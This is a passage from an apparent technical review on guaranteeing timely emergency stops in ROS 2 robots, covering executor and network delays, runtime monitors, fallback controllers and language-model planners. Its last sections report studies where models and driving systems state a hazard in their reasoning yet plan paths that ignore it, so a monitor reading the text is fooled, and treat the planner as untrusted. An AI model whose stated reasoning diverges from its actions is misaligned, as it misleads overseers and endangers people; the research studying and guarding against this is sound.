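2. It runs them one at a time, timers first, and never interrupts a callback that has started.
3. It looks for new callbacks only when it has finished all of these.

Suppose the executor has just collected a map update that takes 150 ms and a battery report that takes 90 ms when the detector's message arrives. The message waits 240 ms for both to finish, which raises the robot's total response time from 310 to 550 ms. Any timer that becomes ready during that wait also runs before the message. Giving the stop callback a higher priority does not help, because the executor does not consider the callback until the next collection.

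Using several threads does not by itself solve the problem. Teper and colleagues found that the standard multi-threaded executor could postpone a low-priority callback indefinitely, a fault that two earlier timing analyses had missed. They proposed a change to the executor and proved that it prevents the indefinite delay.

Buffers add another delay. A subscriber handles waiting messages in order of arrival, one per round of the executor. If five older detector messages are waiting and each round takes 100 ms, a new warning waits at least half a second. A long buffer therefore prevents lost messages but can delay an urgent one. According to the survey, a buffer with two places is enough to prevent loss if the topic has a single publisher that waits until each message has been sent. In some systems, overwriting old messages with new ones increases the longest delay.

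**Message transport** is harder to bound. ROS 2 usually sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard with several implementations. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* that earlier analyses commonly assume the network loses no packets. To recover messages lost on a wireless network, the DDS sender regularly transmits a "heartbeat" listing what it has sent, the receiver replies with what is missing, and the sender transmits it again. Any of these packets can also be lost.

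Suppose each packet arrives with probability 0.9 and the stop command fits into one packet. If the first attempt fails, each heartbeat recovers the command with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, because the heartbeat, the reply and the new copy must all arrive. The chance that the command is still missing after three heartbeats is 0.1 × 0.271³, or about one in 500. This chance shrinks with every heartbeat but never reaches zero, so the command can't be guaranteed to arrive by any deadline.

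Lee and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each delay is. Across 270 test scenarios, their predictions of the average delay were off by 1.82% on average. Their model leaves out queues and transmission time, and it treats packet losses as independent, but a robot that drives behind a thick wall may lose many packets in a row. *Probabilistic Reaction Time Analysis* extends the idea to a whole chain and bounds the probability that the reaction takes longer than a chosen limit. If the stop command must always meet its deadline, it should not travel over a wireless network.

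Each existing analysis covers only part of the system. In the survey's comparison, three methods bound the reaction time of ROS 2 systems. One omits the operating system, another omits message transport, and the third omits both. All three need a worst-case execution time for every callback. Dust and colleagues instead use model checking, with ready-made UPPAAL templates for ROS 2 callbacks, channels and executors. These templates can also reveal buffer overflows, but they too leave out parts of the system.

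These bounds also depend on the software version. Škoudlil, Sojka and Hanzálek (2025) report that, since the 2024 release, Jazzy, the order in which the executor runs callbacks of the same type is no longer predictable. The 2026 release, Lyrical Luth, adds an executor that takes events from a queue (*ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*). A later forum post, *Proposal*, suggests making this executor the default and eventually removing the older ones. At the time of the post, the executor's queue could still grow without limit, so there was no bound on how long an event at the end could wait. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) notes that Zenoh, a transport alternative to DDS, has had top-level support since 2025. A bound for one implementation of DDS does not apply to Zenoh.

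Another approach is to replace the executor's scheduling altogether. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, run unmodified ROS 2 code under Lingua Franca, a language that coordinates programs by logical time. The program calculates a timestamp for each event, and callbacks run in timestamp order regardless of which message arrives first. On a test system based on the driving software Autoware, the callbacks ran in the same order every time and the delays were consistent. The conversion does not work if several nodes publish on the same topic, so an agent and a bumper sensor could not share a "stop" topic. A fixed order also does not guarantee that deadlines are met, because a computation that takes longer than planned still delays the real output.

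### Planners that may take too long

The time budget allows the agent only 60 ms because its response is ready-made. If the robot instead has to find a way around the person, it needs a planner, which may have no useful worst-case time. Searching a large map may usually take 50 ms but several seconds in a crowded corridor. A budget based on the typical time doesn't prove that the response will always meet the deadline, and one based on the worst case would exceed it.

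The solution is to guarantee a fallback that needs no search, and to let the planner improve on it if there is time. With the agent's cycle every 100 ms, the chain needs 410 of the 500 ms, so the agent can wait 90 ms for a route in addition to its own 60 ms:

□(b → ◇≤0.15 (send_route ∨ send_stop))

After a lost frame, however, the robot has no time to wait. A safer design sends the stop command at once and lets the planner search while the robot brakes. The robot slows down more often than it needs to, but a slow planner can no longer cause a collision. Uber's software in Tempe instead held back braking for a second.

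The cut-off must also work while the planner is busy. If the planner and the timer that should cut it off share a single-threaded executor, a three-second search can delay the timer by up to three seconds, because the executor never interrupts a callback. The timer therefore needs its own thread with a higher priority. Škoudlil and colleagues tested such an arrangement for ROS 2 programs written in Rust. In a driving case study, they measured that a time-critical chain kept its timing while a slow planner ran alongside it, but they did not prove that it always would. The library they used also drops new events when a queue of 11 is full, so a stop event could be lost and never get a response.

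*Maxwait* (2026) shows how to build the fallback into the program, using the example of an emergency braking program written in Lingua Franca. A timer triggers the braking decision, which waits for lidar and radar data only up to a fixed limit. If data is missing by then, the program runs a fault handler instead. Because the timer is local, this works even if the whole network fails, as long as the computer that controls the brake keeps running.

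### Fault-tolerant time intervals

Safety standards define related time limits. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes a fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines this as the minimum time from a fault in the system to a possible hazardous event. IEC 61508, a more general standard, has a similar concept called process safety time, according to a Texas Instruments safety manual.

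As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, the time for handling a fault has two parts, and their sum must be less than the fault-tolerant interval:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The reaction ends when the system reaches a safe state. For a car that cannot simply switch itself off, reaching that state may mean handing control to a backup. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) covers the logic that chooses between a normal and a backup driving channel, and requires every switch-over to finish within the interval.

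Suppose the delivery robot's camera freezes just as a person steps out 1.5 m ahead. The wheel controller treats the camera as failed after 300 ms without a frame, then needs 50 ms to apply the brakes. The total of 350 ms is within the half second the robot has. A planner that misses its cut-off can be analysed the same way, with the timer as the detection and the fallback as the reaction.

The result depends on when the interval ends. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers currently decide by subjective judgement when the hazardous event begins. If they choose the moment of contact, the interval for the delivery robot is one second. A controller that took 800 ms to notice the frozen camera would start braking after 850 ms, within the interval, but the robot would still hit the person at about 1.25 m/s. If the reaction time ends when braking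 starts, the interval has to end at the last moment when braking can still prevent contact, making it 0.5 seconds long.

The fault-tolerant time interval also starts at a fault, whereas the deadline in □(h → ◇≤d e) starts at the hazard. A person who steps into the corridor is a hazard but not a fault in the robot's electronics. If all the robot's components work as designed but together take 600 ms to apply the brakes, the robot can meet every fault-tolerant time interval and still hit the person.

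## Monitoring the response while the system runs

A proof made in advance that the response will meet its deadline depends on assumptions, such as a maximum processing time for the detector or a limit on lost messages. A monitor can check whether the response arrives in time on the real robot. Because it observes only the run so far, it can never determine whether certain requirements are met.

### What a finite run can settle

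Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts on the run so far:

- **true**, if every possible continuation satisfies the property
- **false**, if no continuation satisfies it
- **inconclusive** in all other cases

One example is ¬p U init, which requires that a bad event, p, does not happen before a program has initialised. The verdict is inconclusive until either p or init occurs. It becomes false if p comes first and true if init comes first.

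For □(p → ◇q), the verdict is always inconclusive. After any finite run, q could be true at every later point, which would satisfy the property, or p could occur again with no q after it, which would violate it. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer and colleagues use this property to motivate splitting the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The verdict is "presumably false" while a trigger has not yet had a response, and "presumably true" otherwise. A "presumably false" verdict can't serve as an alarm for the delivery robot, because it would occur during every normal reaction.

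A deadline makes violations detectable. The formula □(p → ◇≤d q) becomes permanently false if more than d seconds pass after a detected hazard (p) without an executed action (q). It can't be confirmed as true while the robot keeps running, because the next hazard could still go unanswered. A month without alarms therefore shows only that the monitor detected no violation in that month.

The property □(h → (¬k U (e ∧ ¬k))) requires that once a hazard is detected (h), the robot stop (e) before touching anyone (k). A monitor can report a violation when contact occurs, but by then the report is useful only for investigating the accident. The robot also violates the property if it drives on forever without stopping or touching anyone, but no monitor can ever report this because the property sets no deadline for stopping.

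### A monitor for a bounded response

The monitor keeps a list of triggers that are still waiting for a response:

1. When a trigger arrives, it stores the trigger's identifier and the time by which the response is due.
2. When a matching response arrives in time, it deletes the entry.
3. When the clock passes the due time of an entry that is still on the list, it reports a violation.

Suppose the hospital's robot must alert a nurse within 60 seconds of detecting a fallen patient, and two patients fall shortly after each other.

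| Time (s) | Event | Entries on the list afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | robot detects patient A | A, due at 60 | inconclusive |
| 20 | robot detects patient B | A, due at 60; B, due at 80 | inconclusive |
| 50 | alert for B | A, due at 60 | inconclusive |
| just after 60 | none | none | false |
| 75 | alert for A | none | false |

Without identifiers, the alert at 50 seconds would clear both entries and the monitor would miss the violation. For a stop, one response may answer every trigger, so the monitor needs only the due time of the oldest unanswered trigger, not identifiers or a list. A response that arrives by then is also in time for all the later triggers.

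The monitor also has to treat braking as an ongoing state, not a single event. If a second person steps out while the robot is already braking for the first, no new "brakes applied" event will occur, and a monitor that waits for one would raise a false alarm.

Many tools instead use formulas about the past, which have a definite value at every step. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, monitored the software that reports a drone's battery status. Whenever this software accepts battery reading i, it must publish a status for that reading within 100 time steps. Their formula is equivalent to requiring that, at every step and for every i, at least one of these is true:

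- The status for i is arriving now.
- The status for i arrived earlier.
- The software did not accept reading i 100 or more steps ago.

If the status is missing when the limit expires, all three are false. A late status makes the formula true again, so the monitor has to record that the formula was once false.

The third step of the algorithm needs a clock that runs even when no messages arrive. The monitors generated in *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) run only when new data comes in, and the paper leaves fixed-clock execution to future work. If messages stop arriving on every topic after a hazard, such a monitor never detects that the deadline has passed. The length of a time step is also unclear. One of the paper's requirements is that a drone's motor current must fall "within 10 seconds" after a period of strong wind and high current. The monitor runs whenever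 a new wind or current value arrives. If each run counts as one step and both values arrive once a second, ten steps take only five seconds.

### Where to observe the response

The monitor can take its evidence that the robot has stopped from several points in the chain.

| Observation point | Evidence of a response | Failures that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's beliefs | the agent adds `stopped` | The agent never sent the command, or the command had no effect. |
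| the command topic | the agent publishes a stop message | The wheel controller never received the command, another program overrode it, or the brakes failed. |
| actuator feedback | the wheel controller reports zero wheel speed | The wheels have locked but the robot is sliding on a wet floor. |
| independent motion sensor | a separate sensor shows the robot at rest | The motion sensor itself is faulty. |

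The motion sensor comes closest to observing the effect, but it warns last and doesn't show which component failed. A monitor on the command topic can report a missing command before the brakes are due to act. An engineer can therefore use several monitors and give each link its own deadline from the time budget. If the command arrives on time but the wheels keep turning, the fault lies between the command topic and the wheels.

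Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues had the drone's receiving programs publish a confirmation for each message they processed, because sending a message does not guarantee that it is processed.

A timer that starts when the detector's message arrives will not start if the detector misses a person, so the perception monitors described earlier must catch those cases. It also starts late, because the message may arrive up to 180 ms after the person steps out. In the faster delivery robot, the brakes must act within 500 ms of the person stepping out, so the monitor can allow at most 320 ms after the message arrives.

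### The nuclear-store rover's monitors

Luckcuck and colleagues generate monitors for the nuclear-store rover directly from its contracts. They write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), which also records the topic that carries each input and output. Their tool, VANDA, extracts the node's name, topics and guarantees from a contract and translates the guarantees into rules in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML). It also writes a configuration file that lists the topics to watch. Another tool, ROSMonitoring, uses the rules and the configuration file to create a monitor node, which publishes an error message whenever a rule fails.

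VANDA doesn't translate the contracts' assumptions. This leaves less for the monitors to check, but they can't distinguish a faulty node from one that received invalid input. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that one node's assumptions mostly follow from another node's guarantees, which a monitor already checks. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover assumptions about the environment.

The monitors can read only ROS topics, but the agent runs outside ROS and keeps its beliefs in its own memory. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore added code that publishes internal information, such as which waypoint the agent believes the rover is at. The monitor then compares the agent's commands with those beliefs, so if the agent is wrong about the rover's waypoint, a command that suits the wrong waypoint still passes.

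For dangerous radiation, the generated rule requires every message on a topic called `Snapshot` to satisfy

(status = green) ∨ (command = move to waypoint 0)

The rule has two strengths. It treats any status other than "green" as dangerous, including a misspelt one. It also refers to the move command, whereas the property that AJPF checked was satisfied by the belief `going(0)`. The monitor could therefore detect that a programmer had deleted the move command, provided that `Snapshot` contains the command the agent actually sent.

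However, the rule doesn't specify an order or a deadline. It compares a status and a command from the same message, so it fails if a message reports "red" before the agent has had time to respond, even though the contract allows the response to come "eventually". If the software publishes `Snapshot` only after the agent has responded, the monitor can't detect a slow response. RML can describe one event following another, but the rules that VANDA generated for the agent don't use this. Luckcuck and colleagues plan to add ordering and real-time limits to RCL.

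The rule may also be faulty because it takes the coordinates of waypoint 0 from a field called `wayPNow`. If this field holds the rover's current waypoint, as its name suggests, the rule would reject a correct command to leave waypoint 7 for the exit. A test with dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 would show whether this happens.

Luckcuck and colleagues measured the overhead by timing the mission with and without monitors and averaging the times over 30 runs. In the mission, the rover met dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door. They describe the added time as "negligible", but the rover spends most of a mission driving, so a delay of a few milliseconds per message would barely change the total. The delay per message matters more for an emergency stop. The agent's monitor was also set only to log messages, which takes less time than holding each one until a check has finished.

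### Message order, clocks and shared sensors

Messages on the same topic usually arrive in order, but messages on different topics may not. In the drone, battery status messages often reached the monitor before the readings they described, so the monitor frequently reported false violations in every run. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues fixed this by adding a timestamp to each message and keeping a buffer for each topic. The monitor processes the message with the earliest timestamp, but only when every buffer contains at least one message. With this change, all the verdicts were correct.

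The fix causes long waits if one topic is rarely used. The drone's software requested a change to its warning lights only when the battery status changed, so other messages piled up until the next request. The effect would be worse for an emergency stop. If the agent never sends a stop command, the buffer for stop commands stays empty, so the monitor never processes the hazard signal and can't detect that the response is missing. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues plan to add timeouts. An engineer can also avoid the problem by monitoring a topic that always has new messages, such as wheel speed.

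**Clock differences** matter when the trigger and the response carry timestamps from different computers. If the clocks may differ by up to 20 ms, a measured delay of 290 ms could be anywhere from 270 to 310 ms. With a limit of 300 ms, the monitor must raise the alarm at measured delays above 280 ms to catch every violation, but avoiding all false alarms would require a threshold of 320 ms. When the response is a stop, the lower threshold is safer. The monitor could use its own clock to record when both messages arrive, but any difference in their travel times would distort the result.

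If the response message is lost, the monitor raises a false alarm, which people will notice, but if the trigger is lost, the monitor starts no timer and can miss a real violation. Numbering the messages would let the monitor detect the gap and report that its verdict is unreliable. The detector can also repeat the hazard signal for every camera frame in which it finds the person.

A fault in **shared sensors** can give the monitor and the controller the same wrong data. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues describe such a problem on Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Its joint sensors can return faulty position data that looks the same as the effect of a strong force on the joint. A monitor that reads only those sensors can't distinguish the two. For the delivery robot, a second measurement of motion is useful only if it doesn't depend on the wheel sensors or their power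 supply.

A monitor that shares a computer with the system it checks can slow that system down. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a monitor that avoids this by running on separate hardware and passively reading the messages on the system's data bus. In *A Containerized ROS-compliant Verification Environment for Robotic Systems*, Aldegheri, Bombieri and colleagues instead move the monitors' work between the robot and the cloud when the robot's computer is short of capacity. This suits properties that can be checked with some delay, but a monitor for an emergency stop shouldn't depend on a network connection.

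### Three monitoring tools

ROSMonitoring separates the program that intercepts messages from the "oracle", the program that checks the property, so engineers can use any logic for which they have an oracle. In its online filtering mode, the monitor holds each message until the oracle returns a verdict, and can block messages that violate the property.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the ROSMonitoring tool to ROS 2 actions, which handle long tasks such as driving to a ward. To measure how much time monitoring adds, the tests used a very short action that calculates Fibonacci numbers and an oracle that approves everything. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, the median run took 6.52 times as long with monitoring as without. That ratio would be far smaller for an action that lasts a minute, so the added time per action is more informative. This was about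 5 to 8 ms for a single client and server. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 ms more per action. These are medians, so they can't serve as worst-case figures in a time budget. The actions also ran one at a time, while a busy robot may have several monitored actions waiting for the same oracle.

**Copilot** is a monitoring language that Perez and colleagues connected to FRET through a tool called Ogma. Ogma and Copilot convert FRET's past-time formula for a requirement into C code that runs in predictable time. The monitors can report violations but can't block messages. A report is an empty message, and no message means no violation, so a crashed monitor looks the same as a safe robot. To distinguish the two, the monitor could regularly publish "no violation", and the wheel controller could stop the robot when these messages cease. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical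 Systems* (2020) notes that engineers can check Copilot's generated code for arithmetic errors, but that this doesn't show that the code implements the property correctly.

**R2U2** runs as software or on a configurable chip. It uses Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic, in which every temporal operator has a time limit, including "always". If a delivery lasts at most 600 seconds, the requirement that the robot brakes within half a second of every hazard signal becomes, with steps of 0.1 seconds,

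□[0,6000] (s → ◇[0,5] braking)

The monitor can give the verdict "true" for this formula once the delivery and the last half second are over. It also gives a verdict for each moment in the run. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* (2025) presents a version in the programming language Rust that uses less memory and responds faster. The researchers verified its code with a proof tool. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) report in *R2U2 Playground* that R2U2 has run on aircraft, spacecraft and robots, but that its effectiveness depends heavily on correct configuration.

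| | ROSMonitoring | FRET with Copilot | R2U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | any with a suitable oracle, including RML and past-time logics | past-time logic generated from FRETish | temporal logic with a limit on every operator |
| Timing support | limits in time steps; sorting by timestamp in the ROS 1 version | limits in time steps; predictable execution time; no fixed clock in the 2022 ROS 2 version | limits in time steps; runs in real time |
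| Response to a violation | reports it, blocks the message, or rejects or cancels an action | reports it | reports the time and the verdict |
| Measured cost | about 5 to 20 ms per short action | no figures from Perez and colleagues | less delay and memory in the Rust version than before |

Copilot's predictable code or R2U2 on separate hardware is better suited to a stop that must happen within half a second. ROSMonitoring is more useful for blocking conflicting commands.

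### Acting before the deadline

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that some violations are unacceptable even if a monitor detects them. The faster delivery robot must start braking within 500 ms of the person stepping out to avoid hitting them. If the monitor raises its alarm at 500 ms, delivering the stop command takes another 20 ms and applying the brakes takes 50 ms, so braking begins at 570 ms and the robot hits the person at about 0.56 m/s.

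The monitor therefore needs an earlier internal deadline that leaves time for a fallback. Suppose it checks its list every 10 ms and can send a stop command directly to the wheel controller. The detector's message may arrive 180 ms after the hazard, so the time left for the normal response is

500 − 180 − 10 − 20 − 50 = 240 ms

after the message. According to the time budget, the normal response applies the brakes within 230 ms of the message. The internal deadline is therefore just late enough not to interrupt a normal stop, but a clock error of 20 ms would be enough to cause false alarms.

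Monitoring the command instead of the brakes leaves more time for the fallback to act. The agent should send its command within 160 ms of the detector's message. If it doesn't, the fallback applies the brakes at most 180 + 160 + 10 + 20 + 50 = 420 ms after the hazard, which leaves 80 ms to spare. This monitor can't detect a command that gets lost on its way to the wheels, so the robot also needs the later check on the brakes. A needless stop delays a delivery robot by a few seconds, but sudden braking on a road can be dangerous.

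The fallback also has to stop the action itself. Paltrinieri and Ferrando explain that blocking the progress messages of a ROS 2 action hides them from the client but doesn't stop the robot, because the server keeps carrying out the goal. The monitor has to cancel the goal instead. If the violation is in the request for a new goal, the monitor must send back a rejection, because a client that receives no answer would keep waiting.

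A test of goal rejection used a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. The monitor allowed driving only with the arm folded or in a carrying position, and rejected new arm movements and requests to open the gripper during the drive. When a program sent a request to open the gripper two metres into a drive, the unmonitored robot dropped its box, while the monitored one kept hold of it and drove on. Under the published rules, the robot could still drive while unfolding its arm, because the joints may still count as folded if the arm has only just begun to unfold when the request to drive arrives.

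Rejecting bad requests doesn't help when the fault is a missing stop command. Cancelling the drive can help only if the navigation software can still process the cancellation. A fallback for an emergency stop should therefore bypass that software and send the stop command directly to the wheel controller.

### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture switches controllers according to the robot's physical state, whereas a deadline monitor acts only after the normal software fails. A decision module chooses between an advanced controller, which does the normal work and may be too complex to verify, and a simple verified controller. It keeps the advanced controller in charge only while the simple one could still keep the robot safe if it took over at the next check.

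Except in places such as the fire doorway, where the delivery robot can't safely stay, its simple controller can just brake, and the braking proof supplies the switching condition. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot has a braking distance of 0.75 m. If the decision module checks every 50 ms and the brakes take another 50 ms to act, the robot travels up to 0.15 m before it slows down. The distance reading may also be 180 ms old, which adds 0.27 m. The decision module therefore has to switch to braking whenever the reported distance to a person standing still is less than

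0.75 + 0.15 + 0.27 = 1.17 m

The switch back should require a larger distance, so that the robot doesn't alternate between the two controllers.

With this design, the robot still stops even if the agent ignores the person or crashes. The proof must show that the simple controller is safe from every state where it might take over, that the decision module always switches in time, and that the advanced controller can't block the switch. The third condition can fail if both controllers share a processor, and the whole proof assumes that the distance readings are correct.

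VeriPhy's sandbox uses the same idea, braking when an unverified controller's choice fails a check. Paltrinieri and Ferrando list SOTER, which adds this kind of protection to ROS robots, among related work. They also cite work by Desai and colleagues, who model-check a robot's high-level software under assumptions about its lower-level controllers and monitor those assumptions to detect when one no longer holds.

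## Planners built on language models

A fallback controller that brakes in time works regardless of what software writes the robot's plans, but proofs about the plans themselves are harder when a language model writes them. A language model generates text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from probabilities computed from the text so far. As a planner, it receives an instruction, a scene description and a list of available actions, and writes a sequence of those actions.

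AJPF can verify a programmed agent because the programmer has written all the agent's plans in advance. A language model has no such plan library to explore, and the same input can produce a plan with a stop command on one run and without one on the next.

The model may also write "there is a person ahead, so I will stop", but the list of actions that follows need not contain a stop command. If t means that the planner's text mentions the person, □(s → ◇t) corresponds to a belief property, but the hospital still needs □(s → ◇c). Several tests from 2026 measure the gap between the two properties.

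### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same simulated kitchen hazards in two roles. As an outside judge, the model had to name the hazard, such as a phone in a sink. While carrying out a household task in that kitchen, it had to choose the action that removed the hazard before continuing. The models received only images in some runs, and images with a text description of the objects and their states in others.

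| Model | Input | Hazards recognised | Hazards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images and text | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | images | 35.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | images and text | 57.2% | 19.7% |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro results cover only 100 examples because of the cost. Poor planning in general does not explain the gap, since Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of the steps without a hazard. Most of the wrong actions were steps towards the household goal. The recognition scores may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize hazards, because nearly all of them also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes that had none.

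Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had a separate copy of the model judge each scene and pass its answer to the planner. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the share of hazards removed rose from 19.7% to 32.5%, although the judge recognised 57.2%. Removal of appliance hazards rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but removal of fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) described every scene in text so that perception errors could not affect the results. Nine models classified 1,000 single actions as safe or unsafe, then wrote plans for 243 household tasks with an average of 12 potential hazards each. Qwen3-32B did best on the single actions, with 92.6% correct, but at most 51% of its plans avoided every hazard, and at most 31% also completed the task. The best model at planning, Gemini-3-pro, did both in 78.19% of its plans.

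Part of that drop comes from errors compounding across hazards. Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of the unsafe single actions. If it handled each of 12 hazards independently with that probability, only 36% of its plans would handle all 12. Stronger evidence of a gap is that the models left 57% of the hazards they encountered unmitigated, even after reviewing their own plans. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

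### Driving models that mention the pedestrian

Some driving systems now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into a planned path and may write out their reasoning first. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 real driving scenes, at a point the vehicle would reach within two seconds. Only the pixels showing the object and its shadow changed, so any change in the planned path came from the inserted object.

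The six models tested included two built on video generators. For pedestrians, four models produced at most 2.1 percentage points more safe paths than if they had ignored the person. The other two, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, mentioned the pedestrian in their reasoning but mostly failed to avoid the person. Even in the best case for any model, 62% of the paths were unsafe. Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the improvements.

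In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for where Alpamayo 1.5 fails to turn a detected hazard into action. They compared simulated scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle blocked the lane. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from the model's internal data, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. Path length depended mainly on the car's recent speed.

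In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning texts with an instruction to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text. But it shows that a monitor checking the text would have recorded a correct response in almost every case.

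Cercola and colleagues also let the model replan as it drove, to see whether it would correct a bad path later. In 24 scenes where it had to brake for a stopped car, it slowed down by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. Without changing the model's weights, they then added a term to the path generator that used the car's exact position to push paths away from it. The model then hit the car in none of the 24 scenes. This suggests that the model could produce a braking path, but the hazard had too little influence on which path it produced.

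*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) offers a way to score the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its path. An evaluator compares the model's output before and after a hazard is added to the scene, and gives full marks for consistency only if the reasoning and the path agree with each other and with the hazard.

### Checking each plan before it runs

Engineers cannot list a language model's plans in advance, but they can check each one as it arrives. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a language model to translate a plan into a graph of states and transitions, and the requirement into temporal logic. The model checker NuSMV then checks whether the plan satisfies the formula. The check still applies when the same input produces different plans, but each result covers only one plan.

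Some tools of this kind rely at least partly on a language model's judgment, which is not a proof. *VerifyLLM* (2025) also translates plans into temporal logic but has a language model judge the plans. *U-Define* (2026) uses both formal verification and a language model's evaluation to check plans against users' hard and soft constraints.

The translation is a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language kept the original meaning. A model checker given the wrong formula will check the wrong property. An engineer can write the formula for a known hazard by hand, and an ordinary program can translate the plan if the planner may use only a fixed list of actions.

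A plan has an end, so Dantas and colleagues read "eventually" as "before the plan ends". Suppose the language model writes this plan for the delivery robot:

```
drive_to(corridor); drive_to(ward); open_compartment
```

The plan satisfies □(person_ahead → ◇send_stop), but only vacuously, because nobody appears in it. To check for a real response, the checker has to let a person appear at any step, and the plan has to include what the robot does then. Alternatively, the robot can request a new plan whenever the detector reports someone, and the checker can require that plan to begin with `send_stop`. Approval then establishes that the plan contains the response, but the executive still has to carry it out.

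If the checker rejects the new plan, the robot has no stop command at all. Filters that examine one action at a time have the same limitation. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a tool called the Safety Chip removes each proposed action that would violate a temporal-logic constraint. Such a filter can enforce

□(person_ahead → ¬drive)

but it cannot enforce □(person_ahead → ◇send_stop), because it cannot make a missing action happen. If the wheels are still following an earlier `drive` command, blocking the next one leaves the robot rolling. A filter leads to a stop only if the wheel controller brakes by default when permission to move is missing. RoboGuard, which the same overview describes, goes further than a veto. It generates a controller that reconciles the plan with the safety rules, so it can change what the robot does.

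Blocking unsafe actions may not be enough for agents to complete their tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues review a study in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions by software agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers caution that this finding rests on one study.

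### Why checking k steps does not prove "eventually"

To cover more than one plan, an engineer could check every run up to some length k. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes this for business software. In its example, an agent must eventually file a report on every transaction above $10,000. The paper defines the check but does not test it.

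Suppose the checker examines runs of k = 10 steps, and in one run the trigger occurs at step 8 with no response by step 10. Counting this run as a failure could reject an agent that would have responded at step 11, but counting it as a pass could accept an agent that never responds. The check can prove a bounded response. If every ten-step run shows a response within three steps of each trigger up to step 7, the property holds for those seven steps.

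A model checker such as AJPF can check a program with a limited number of states beyond k steps by looking for loops in which the response never occurs. This rarely works for a language model because its next output depends on all the text so far. The text grows with every step, so the same state almost never recurs.

Checking every run is also impractical. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion sequences. Tuan and Sanyal therefore define a probabilistic version, which requires the property to hold with probability at least 1 − δ over runs of length up to k.

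### Estimating probabilities from recorded runs

Such probabilities can come from recorded runs. Counting how often one kind of situation follows another gives a Markov chain, like those built for TaxiNet. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which uses a probabilistic model to predict violations while an agent runs and warn of them early.

Estimates of this kind can support a response property about the language model itself, but only a probabilistic one. If engineers stage 300 independent encounters with a person in the corridor and the planner sends the stop command in time in all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

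The figure applies only to the tested version of the model, with the same instructions and mix of situations. A Markov chain also treats all situations in one state as alike, but the language model may choose different actions in two encounters that both count as "person ahead, robot moving" because the text before them differs.

### An untrusted planner inside a proved executive

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumptions about the language model. It treats the planner as an arbitrary function that returns a list of actions, and proves what the executive around it guarantees for every such function. The simulated rover maintains equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. Two of its operations are irreversible. Removing a module from a powered unit damages the connector, and cargo locks in place once it is handed over.

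The executive applies a different rule to each kind of action:

- It runs a reversible action unless it has evidence that a precondition is false. After a failed attempt, it measures the doubtful preconditions before trying again.
- It runs an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every precondition. If some are unconfirmed, it first carries out the cheapest set of measurements that would settle them.

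The planner's own statements never count as confirmation. If the language model writes that ground control has approved a removal, the executive still waits for the reply from Earth.

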